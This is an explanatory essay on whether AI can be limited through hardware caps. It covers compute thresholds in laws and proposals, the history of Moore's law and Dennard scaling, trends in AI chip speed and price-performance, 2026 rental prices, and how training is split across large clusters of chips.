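# Moore's law, growing computing capacity and the feasibility of limiting AI through hardware

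## What it means to limit AI through hardware, and what Moore's law says

Modern AI systems run on specialised computer chips, and the most capable systems need thousands of them. Some governments already restrict these chips. Some researchers and campaigners want to go much further and hold back AI itself by limiting hardware. The difficulty is that computers keep getting faster and cheaper, so a limit that seems strict today may seem loose in ten years.

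Compute is the amount of calculation that someone uses or has available. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of those operations a machine can perform each second. AI developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over a large body of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or do a task. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but people ask for so many answers that most AI compute goes to inference, according to the survey *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

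Besides compute, a developer needs data and algorithms. Both are information, as is a trained model, and once somebody has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them for almost nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, treats stopping the use of already released models as infeasible and tries to prevent only large modifications to them, which take a lot of chips.

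Chips are easier to regulate, and Ansari (2026) gives the standard reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Large training runs need buildings that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to sell chips. FLOP can be counted, unlike "dangerous knowledge". Few firms make advanced chips, which also helps, although Ansari thinks that advantage is shrinking. But hardware is a proxy for what people worry about, and the treaty's drafters write that they would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do.

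### Four kinds of hardware limit

A hardware limit is any rule that caps chip performance, cluster size, training compute or chip production. Its threshold is the number at which the rule begins to apply. A cluster is a set of chips joined by fast links to work on one task.

The United States has limited the performance of chips sold to Chinese organisations since October 2022, when it barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 addressed cluster size by requiring cloud companies to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with links above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute, placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. No government has capped chip production to slow AI, but *Toward a Global Regime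 for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes production quotas as one part of a "Compute Pause Button".

The European rule and the American order impose paperwork and duties above a computing threshold, but they ban nothing. Other proposals would impose bans, at very different levels. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in several such schemes, distinguishing the level at which an activity becomes illegal from the level at which it needs a licence or monitoring. Aguirre and Miotti would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25, and the draft treaty above 10^24, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. The treaty would also put clusters of as few as 16 H100s under supervision. The H100, made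 by the American company Nvidia, was the leading AI chip of 2023, and computing capacity is now measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

### From chips to training compute

A simple identity connects the four limits:

training compute = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time fetching numbers from memory and waiting for one another. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin puts it at 30 to 75% at best and notes that it falls as more processors share the job.

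Take one H100. Its peak is just under 10^15 FLOP/s with the 16-bit numbers common in training, say 9.9×10^14. A year has about 3.15×10^7 seconds. At 40% utilisation the chip performs

1 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 1.2×10^22 FLOP

in a year. About 800 such chips would therefore reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a year, and 10,000 of them would reach it in a month.

These calculations are sensitive to their inputs. The treaty's drafters estimate that 16 H100s would need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, their threshold for monitoring. To finish in a week, every chip would have to sustain slightly more than its 16-bit peak, and at 40% of that peak the work would take about 18 days. The estimate makes sense if the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. FLOP therefore has a small weakness as a legal unit, because the count doesn't reflect the precision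 of each operation.

The identity also shows how a developer could work around each limit. A cap on chip performance limits only FLOP/s per chip, so a developer restricted to chips a quarter as fast can buy four times as many or train for four times as long, with some loss of utilisation. A cap on cluster size limits the product of the first two factors, so the developer has to train for longer instead. How much longer depends heavily on the cap. Aguirre's scheme also bans processing speeds above 10^20 FLOP/s, and a cluster at that limit with 40% utilisation would reach his training ban of 10^27 FLOP in nine or ten months. Under Miotti's speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, the same run would take nearly eight years.

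A cap on training compute covers the whole product and has no such gap, but enforcing it requires knowing how the chips were used. Ansari points out that the existing rules depend on developers reporting their own figures. A production cap limits the supply of new chips but does not affect those already sold.

### What Moore's law says

The growth that complicates all four limits is usually called Moore's law, which people quote in several incompatible versions. Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the original in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), which was about cost. An integrated circuit carries many components, chiefly tiny switches called transistors, on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each gets cheaper, but past a certain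 point so many circuits are defective that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cheapest number of components per circuit was 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year, and he projected that it would be 65,000 in 1975. His evidence was a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Ten years later Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, analyzed the sources of this growth. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) describes a 65,000-fold increase in complexity since 1959. Larger chips explained a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", mostly from leaving less of the chip's surface unused. Moore thought this cleverness could contribute only another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time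 to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

The version of Moore's law that lasted, as Intel's *Press Kit* defines it, is a doubling of transistors on a circuit every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The popular figure of eighteen months is in neither of Moore's papers, but it appears in serious work, including *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, a study of the limits of processor design. None of these numbers comes from a physical principle. The Computer History Museum describes the prediction as self-fulfilling, because chip companies adopted it as a schedule for their engineers.

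For decades it hardly mattered whether Moore's law meant the number of transistors, their speed or their price, because all three improved together, but they no longer do. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) compared the transistor density of Intel's processors with Moore's 1975 forecast and found a shortfall of about 15-fold by 2018. Constantin, who looks at transistors per chip across the industry, thinks the forecast has held. Much of the disagreement may arise because the number of transistors per chip can rise faster than density when chips also grow. Constantin also reports that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has risen since, which would mean the law ended more than a decade ago by the criterion Moore used in 1965, cost. Processor clock speeds have been flat since about 2004.

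### Why speed came to depend on parallel processors

Clock speeds stopped rising for a physical reason. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the effect of shrinking every dimension of a transistor by some factor κ and lowering its voltage by the same factor. The transistor switches κ times faster and uses κ² times less power. It also takes up κ² times less area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. They built devices at κ = 5, and the measured behaviour closely matched the prediction. With κ at about 1.4, each new generation of chips had twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same total power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and for some thirty years it gave programmers faster machines with no effort from them.

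Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage with each generation of chips. A transistor's switching power is proportional to its capacitance, times the square of its voltage, times its frequency. If the voltage stays the same while the transistor shrinks and speeds up, the lower capacitance and higher frequency cancel, and each transistor uses as much power as before. Twice as many of them on the same area then give off twice the heat. In the 2000s the voltage stopped falling, because below a certain level a transistor no longer switches off properly, and the current leaking through it grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage further. Dennard and colleagues had noticed in 1974 that this behaviour "does not scale as desired", but leakage was then too small to matter much. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* dates the end of the scaling to the 90-nanometre generation,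 while Hennessy and Patterson see it slow markedly in 2007 and fade out by 2012.

Each generation of chips still had more transistors, and from 2004 chip makers used them to add processors, or cores, that work side by side. Extra cores speed up a program only where its work can be divided among them. If 1% of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than 100 times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* therefore forecast a gain of only 3.7 to 7.9 times over ten years, even for programs that are easy to divide, if chip size and power stayed fixed.

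Neural networks turned out to suit parallel computing, because training one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and that work divides extremely well. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began to train networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many small cores designed for drawing images, and the present era of AI dates from then. Constantin gives the doubling time of GPU speed as roughly two years, which compounds to 32-fold in a decade, though GPU makers did not hold size and power fixed. The ease of dividing the work makes AI harder to limit through hardware. Work that divides among thousands of cores on one chip will also divide, with some loss, among thousands of chips in one building, and a cap on individual chips would not prevent that.

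### The argument from growth

The case against hardware limits can now be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Computing capacity grows. The same money buys more FLOP/s each year, and the world's total stock rises.
2. People can aggregate capacity. Many slow chips, or a few chips running for longer, can do the work of many fast ones.
3. A hardware limit is a fixed number.
4. Therefore the limit fails, as ordinary hardware comes to supply what the limit was supposed to deny, unless the authorities tighten it without end.

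The first premise requires only that computing capacity keeps rising, whether through better designs, more factories or more spending, so it doesn't depend on Moore's law in any strict form. Predictions that this growth is about to end have a poor record. In 2023 Constantin described a scenario in which slow memory holds back training so much that GPT-5, OpenAI's next large model, arrives in 2040, but OpenAI released it in August 2025.

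The third premise is the easiest to deny, since legislators can write a limit that can be adjusted. The European Commission may revise the AI Act's threshold without going back to the full parliament. But it is not obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better training methods to make any fixed threshold outdated because developers will reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European figure tenfold, to 10^26, because the training compute of leading models has grown so fast. A regulator who wants to cover dangerous models will therefore have reason to lower the threshold, while one who wants to cover only the leading models will have reason to raise it.

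Well before any of these laws, Berglas (2008) proposed a moratorium on faster computers in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*. He reasoned that a small team anywhere might write the decisive program, whereas nobody makes advanced chips in a garage. He compared chips to bomb-grade uranium, which is also much harder to make than the weapon that uses it. He acknowledged that existing machines might already be powerful enough, especially if someone joined them together. Ideally, then, the world would destroy many of them and go back to processors of 10 megahertz with a megabyte of memory, about what a desktop computer had in 1990. He hoped for a delay of "a few decades or centuries".

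The essayist Gwern Branwen took up the idea in *Slowing Moore's Law*, with the narrower aim of delaying computer emulations of human brains, and argued that chip factories are few and costly enough for states to control. He grants that more than sixty years of steady progress look like evidence that nobody can stop it, but answers that nobody has seriously tried. Over those decades governments subsidised the industry and the main chip-making countries fought no major wars on their own soil, so the record shows how computing grows when states support it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, though friendly to regulation, lists hardware progress among the problems of feasibility. It notes that gaming chips, which the American export rules largely exempt, may become strong enough for the uses those rules were meant to prevent.

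## How fast AI chips improve in speed, price and energy use

The argument from growth starts from the claim that the same money buys more computing each year, which is true of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, compared Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with its GB300 of 2025. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys roughly 37 times as much performance as it did nine years earlier.

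Performance here means Total Processing Performance (TPP), a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same for both. TPP therefore doesn't increase when a chip runs faster only because it uses shorter numbers. American export rules for AI chips also use TPP.

### Where the gains come from

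Moore's law in the strict sense explains only the part of the gain that comes from smaller transistors. A chip maker that fits twice as many transistors into the same area can put twice as many arithmetic circuits there. The industry can repeat this with every generation for as long as transistors keep shrinking.

A chip maker can also use more silicon. The machines that print circuits with light can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time, and the H100 is already just over 800. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and GB300, joins two large dies (single pieces of silicon) to work as one chip. This adds transistors without shrinking them, but the buyer pays for both dies, so speed per chip rises more than speed per dollar. Nvidia could join four or eight dies, but each increase would require supplying more power and removing more heat.

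AI chips have also improved by using shorter number formats. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and now sometimes 4 bits. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers take up less of the chip, and halving the length of each number lets memory deliver twice as many in the same time.

Chipmakers also introduced circuits for matrix multiplication during the same years. An ordinary core fetches two numbers for every multiplication, while a matrix circuit fetches two small blocks of numbers and multiplies them together. Multiplying two 4-by-4 blocks takes 64 multiplications, for which an ordinary core would fetch 128 numbers. The matrix circuit fetches only the 32 numbers in the blocks, a quarter as many. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* repeats an example from Hennessy and Patterson's 2018 lecture, in which Google's first Tensor Processing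 Unit (TPU), a chip designed around such a circuit, had 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor on neural-network inference and 80 times its energy efficiency.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) measured the combined speedup from short number formats and matrix circuits by comparing each chip with its own speed on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. On average, chips ran about 8 times as fast in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit integers. The H100 gained more, running 15 times as fast with 16 bits and 30 times as fast with 8. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the usual pace.

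But each of these gains can be made only once. A 4-bit format can be halved in length only twice more before it reaches a single bit, and Epoch AI notes that training often needs longer formats than inference does to keep the model accurate. Similarly, once matrix circuits do nearly all of a chip's arithmetic, designers can still refine them but can't repeat the gain from introducing them.

Leaving out matrix circuits and special formats, speed per chip has grown by about 36% a year over the long run, which compounds to 16-fold over nine years. The GB300 is 200 times as fast as the P100, which leaves a factor of roughly 13 that may have come from one-time gains. TPP already corrects for bit length, so most of that factor probably came from matrix circuits, which the P100 did not have.

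### Measured trends in speed and energy use

The 36% figure comes from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), which used 16-bit speeds and found a similar trend in 32-bit arithmetic. Rahman attributes the growth to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and design for AI work. The GB300 comparison suggests that the speed buyers can actually use for AI has grown faster, since a 200-fold increase in nine years is about 80% a year. However, the 80% rate is a poor guide to future growth because so much of it came from one-time changes.

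Epoch AI's 2023 study also measured energy efficiency and memory. The table compares its results with Rahman's and with a newer estimate of price-performance, which is computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, 16-bit | 2.3 years | 36% | Rahman |
| Operations per second per watt, 32-bit | 3.0 years | 26% | Epoch AI, 43 chips, to 2023 |
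| Memory capacity per chip | 4 years | 19% | same study, 47 chips |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4.1 years | 18% | same study, 47 chips |
| Price-performance, 32-bit | 2.1 years | 39% | same study, 33 chips |
| Price-performance, TPP | 1.7 years | 49% | Epoch AI, 24 chips, 2023 to 2025 |

The speed of AI chips has grown faster than their energy efficiency, so they draw more power and give off more heat. If speed doubles every 2.3 years and operations per watt every 3.0, a chip's power draw rises by about 7% a year and doubles in a decade. Under Dennard scaling, the power draw of a chip of a given size would have stayed constant.

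### How much computing a dollar buys

The newer estimate of price-performance counts chips by how many people bought them. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

where the sums run over 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. The result is an average of each chip's performance per dollar, weighted by spending on that chip.

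On a scale where the H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the GB300 scores 2.33, the GB200 1.76 and Google's TPU v6e 5.88. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $32.0 billion on the GB300 and $15.5 billion on the GB200, while the TPU v6e accounted for only $1.6 billion. The average over all 24 chips is weighted by spending, so the TPU v6e raises it only slightly. It comes to about 2.3, very close to the GB300's score.

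A trend line fitted through the twelve quarters shows what a dollar buys rising by 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Over ten years, the low end of that interval would multiply what a dollar buys by about 22, and the high end by about 160.

The growth wasn't steady, either. From 2023 to mid-2024 price-performance rose by only 6% a year. Then spending moved to Blackwell, and chips bought in 2025 gave on average 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. From the first quarter of the period to the last, price-performance rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because most of the rise falls in the middle of the period. The estimate in effect depends on a single change of chip generation, which is weak evidence for a long projection. The P100 comparison does support it, since a 37-fold gain in nine years also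 works out at 49% a year, but it covers only two chips from one company.

Some of the change has little to do with technology. Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves or rent them out, so Epoch AI priced those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This leaves out the large margin that Nvidia's customers pay and makes the chips look cheaper by comparison. The average for most of 2024 would also have been about 8% higher without the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with the export rules.

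Earlier estimates were lower, mostly because their methods differed. Epoch AI's 2023 study, which found growth of 39% a year, used each chip's release price, or a cloud rental price where there was none, and weighted every chip equally regardless of sales. It also measured ordinary 32-bit speed rather than speed in the arithmetic AI developers had moved to, and its data went back to 2010 and ended before Blackwell. The study's interval for the doubling time, 1.6 to 2.9 years, corresponds to growth of 27% to 54% a year. This overlaps heavily with the new interval, so the higher estimate is not good evidence that progress has sped up.

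### Why peak speed misleads

Every figure so far, except those for memory, is about peak arithmetic speed. A chip reaches its peak only if numbers arrive as fast as it can process them, and in inference they often don't.

To produce each token (a word or part of one), a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does about one operation per byte. The H100 reads 3.35×10^12 bytes a second, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis. At its peak of 9.9×10^14 operations a second, it could do about 300 operations for each byte it reads, so serving one user at a time would leave more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

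Operators avoid this waste by answering hundreds of requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. But each request needs memory for its text so far. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, accumulate a lot of text, so memory limits how many of them a chip can serve at once. Models too large for one chip have to pass results between chips, so their speed also depends on the links between those chips.

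SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* shows that measured gains can far exceed what chip specifications suggest. It compared a GB300 rack with a GB200 rack, each with 72 chips, running the same large model. The GB300's specified arithmetic speed is 1.5 times the GB200's and it costs 1.2 times as much per hour, so it should give at most 1.25 times the performance per dollar. The highest measured figure was 2.31 times. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference mainly to the GB300's larger memory, which allows an efficient way of dividing the work that the GB200 has too little memory to use.

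*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) sets out Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s. Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) and reported that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. Much of that growth came from selling more chips. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 removes most of that effect and leaves a gain of about 1.8 times in the agent work done per unit of raw compute.

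Nvidia's own numbers are much larger. Nvidia says the GB300 gives up to 15 times the output per megawatt of the H200, an H100 with more memory, when agents run on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, gives up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300. These figures come from working hardware, but they are maximums. The Rubin figure applies when every user receives 160 tokens a second. An older system probably has to serve very few users at once to reach that speed, which would make the ratio very large. The advantage is likely to be smaller at slower speeds.

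Nvidia also reports that the GB300 can serve up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as the H200 on an independent test designed by Artificial Analysis. The test replays real coding sessions and requires each agent to stay acceptably fast. Even if the typical gain is a fraction of this, it is far above the 26% a year in the table.

Owners can also get more from chips they already have. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes using one group of GPUs for the part of inference that needs the most arithmetic and another for the part that needs the most memory. This raises utilisation significantly without changing peak speed. The best balance depends on the job, as *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the ratio of arithmetic to memory varies substantially between uses such as chatbots and agents that operate a computer.

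A hardware limit written in FLOP/s or TPP does not count memory or links between chips, so a company could stay under it and still buy chips that run agents much better than last year's. The problem is smaller for training, which makes heavier use of raw arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the H100 is still the best value for some training work, while inference on large models runs best on GB300 racks.

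### Physical and economic limits

Forecasts of a slowdown usually start with the size of a transistor. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch on or off. When that energy falls to about the energy of random heat motion, the transistor begins to switch by itself. Constantin cited an estimate that this happens when the gate, the part that controls the current, is 4 to 5 nanometres long, and expected the industry to reach that length by 2030. Transistors made from materials other than silicon might work at smaller sizes. Researchers at Tsinghua University reported a working transistor with a dimension of 0.34 nanometres, but a chip needs many billions of them.

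Printing is a separate obstacle, because light cannot print features much finer than about half its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's planning roadmap, predicted that the method would reach its limit around 2029. X-rays have shorter wavelengths, but they knock electrons loose, which blurs the pattern. The finest features anyone had printed with X-rays were coarser than the finest that ultraviolet light can print.

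Both dates are still in the future, so neither can be confirmed or refuted yet. Progress in ordinary processors has already slowed. According to Peake, the speed of a single core grew by 52% a year in the 1980s and by 3% a year in 2018. Designers responded by specialising, which led to AI chips. The record of AI chips is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because part of their rapid progress came from a one-time move away from general-purpose designs.

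Energy per operation has more room to improve. The most efficient chip in Epoch AI's 2023 data for 32-bit arithmetic performed about 3×10^11 operations per joule, or roughly 3×10^-12 joules per operation. The thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 3×10^-21 joules, a billion times less. The practical minimum is much higher because one operation involves many bits and every switch needs a margin above the noise. Efficiency has been doubling only once every three years, so ten more doublings would take thirty years at that rate.

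Heat may become a limit sooner. Stacking transistors or memory in layers fits more of them on a chip without making them smaller, but the inner layers are hard to cool. Memory is especially sensitive to heat because it loses data faster when warm and must be refreshed more often, which produces more heat. Constantin doubted in 2023 that stacks of more than twelve layers would be practical. Stacked memory was also expensive, costing up to $120 a gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory.

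Manufacturing cost is the limit most visible in today's prices. If the cost per transistor has stopped falling, as Constantin reports, a chip with more transistors has to cost more, and the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did. Performance per dollar has kept rising because designers get more arithmetic from each transistor. The TPU v6e, which Epoch AI priced near its production cost, offers about 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar. This suggests that stronger competition could also make computing cheaper, even if chips stopped improving.

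The forecast behind Constantin's date of 2040 for GPT-5 has fared worst. Memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in twenty years, while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. The forecast held that if bandwidth kept growing at that rate, and developers let the time spent moving data no more than double, training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020.

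The forecast was wrong in several ways. Developers spread training over more chips, each of which added memory. They also found ways to read memory less often, which Constantin had listed as a possible way around the limit. One method, FlashAttention, tripled the training speed of GPT-2, an early language model. Memory also improved faster than the old trend. Between the H100 and the Blackwell chip B200, bandwidth rose from 3.35 to 8 terabytes a second (about 2.4 times) and capacity from 80 to 180 gigabytes (about 2.3 times), according to specifications listed by SemiAnalysis. TPP also rose about 2.3 times, so memory kept pace with it in that generation.

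Constantin's other ways past the limits are at very different stages of development. Specialised chips could bring a tenfold gain, but part of it has already been made. Stacking transistors in two layers would double density, and Intel hoped for a tenfold increase by 2030 with new materials. Switches that use light can be a thousand times faster than transistors, but the channels that guide the light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, so few of them fit on a chip. It therefore seems quite possible that individual chips will improve more slowly in the 2030s, though that would not stop anyone from buying more of them.

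### Prices in 2026

Computing can become more expensive even as chips improve, as it did for many buyers in 2026. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveyed more than a hundred buyers and sellers. Most observers had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell arrived. At 40% utilisation, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would have cost about $12 million at the October price and $16.5 million at the March price.

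Demand from AI agents was the main cause, but a memory shortage made it worse. Contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some operators then delayed or dropped new installations, which tightened supply further. By March, customers could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 to rent on any terms, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

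The newer chips became more expensive as well. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, cites market data in which the price of renting a B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour between early March and late April. Those are spot prices, for short rentals without a contract, and they vary much more than contract prices. Some list prices were still rising in the autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rate for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Spheron, a competitor that tracks such prices.

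The 49% trend reflects none of this, since it uses purchase prices and ends with 2025. A dollar spent renting H100s bought about 28% less computing in March than in October. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand for chips as exceeding supply.

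## How chips are joined into supercomputers, and how much capacity the world has

Demand for AI chips exceeds supply partly because a single training run can occupy tens of thousands of them at once. Limiting the speed of each chip does little to restrict training if developers can do the same work with a larger number of slower chips. That depends on how well they can divide a training run among them.

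Training repeats a short cycle. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The software measures the errors and works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change to reduce them. The result, one number for every weight, is called the gradient. The software then adjusts all the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual estimate of about six operations per weight for each token. The prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes the other four.

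PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, had 540 billion weights, so training it took about 3.2×10^12 operations per token. At two bytes per weight, the model filled 1,080 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 14 of them. Training would take several times as many, because the chips also have to store gradients and running averages. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its own chips.

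### Splitting the data, the layers and the matrices

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Every chip, or group of chips, holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. With a batch of 4 million tokens and 1,000 copies, each copy handles 4,000 tokens. Each copy computes a slightly different gradient, so the copies combine their results in an exchange called an all-reduce, in which each contributes its gradient and receives the average. Every copy then makes the same adjustment to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights and 16-bit gradients, each copy contributes 200 gigabytes at every step.

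Data parallelism doesn't help when a model is too large for one chip. Developers then have to split the model itself, either between layers or within them.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. One group of chips can hold the first twenty layers, another group the next twenty, and so on. Only the output at each boundary has to travel, so pipelines need relatively little communication. However, the chips with the later layers have nothing to do until the first results reach them. To shorten the wait, the software cuts the batch into small pieces and feeds them in one after another, like cars on an assembly line. With p groups of chips and m pieces, the share of time that each group stands idle is

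idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With four groups and 16 pieces, that is 3/19, or about 16%.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer. Part of each layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to every number in the result, and multiplies that by a second matrix B. Suppose one chip holds the left half of A's columns and the top half of B's rows (A₁ and B₁), while another chip holds the rest (A₂ and B₂). Then

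f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each chip can calculate one term on the right independently, and the два terms only have to be added at the end. This halves the memory and arithmetic for each chip, but the chips have to communicate in every layer. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A model with 100 layers therefore needs 400 all-reduces for each piece of the batch, and the chips can do little else during them. The paper recommends using tensor parallelism only within a server, where the links between chips are fastest, and pipelines between servers.

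Large training runs combine all three methods. A run with 64 copies of the model, each divided into 16 groups of layers, with every layer spread over 8 chips, uses 64 × 16 × 8 = 8,192 chips.

### Why utilisation falls as clusters grow

By the same formula, extra chips bring diminishing returns. Suppose a developer has four-group pipelines with 16 pieces each and doubles the number of chips by doubling the number of pipelines. If the batch stays the same size, each pipeline gets only 8 pieces, and its idle share rises from 16% to 27%. Another doubling leaves 4 pieces and an idle share of 43%. With four times as many chips, the developer finishes each step only 2.7 times as fast, before counting communication time.

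A larger batch would keep the pipelines full. But past a certain size, adding more text to each batch helps little, because the extra examples mostly push the weights in the same directions as the rest of the batch. The developer then uses more compute for the same improvement.

Communication adds to the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts it at 10 to 15% for a common form of data parallelism on 64 GPUs, with another 15 to 25% lost to idle time in a four-group pipeline. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, assigning a job to servers at random can make it two to three times slower, because its messages cross congested parts of the network. Good engineering can limit these losses even on large systems, and PaLM's training achieved 46% of peak speed on 6,144 chips.

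*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) finds that tensor parallelism is the better way to divide training among GPUs when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, while data parallelism is better when the bottleneck is latency, the delay before a message arrives. Data parallelism incurs that delay only twice per batch, while tensor parallelism incurs it several times per layer. The paper considers scaling no longer efficient once utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

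Larger clusters also have more frequent breakdowns. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 26 minutes. In ordinary training, all the copies of the model have to finish each step together, so one failed chip can stop the rest until the software replaces it or goes back to a saved version of the model. Operators of large clusters therefore need spare chips and software that recovers quickly.

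### Many weak chips in place of fewer strong ones

Developers can still use slower chips despite these losses. The data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* include each chip's power and price, so we can calculate what it takes to replace one H100. Speed here means peak 8-bit operations per second, which Epoch AI uses to calculate H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Number needed to match one H100 | Their combined power | Their combined price |
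|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 700 W | $25,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.5 | 740 W | $5,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2.8 | 1,130 W | $42,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 3.2 | 1,270 W | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 6.7 | 2,670 W | $80,000 |

To match 100,000 H100s with A100s, the previous generation, an operator would need about 317,000 chips. These would draw 127 megawatts instead of 70, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double the power a data centre needs. The operator would also need more links and would probably get lower utilisation, for the reasons above. The H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, is the worst on this measure, costing about three times as much as the H100 and using nearly four times the power for the same computing. These are serious handicaps, but a rich buyer could overcome them.

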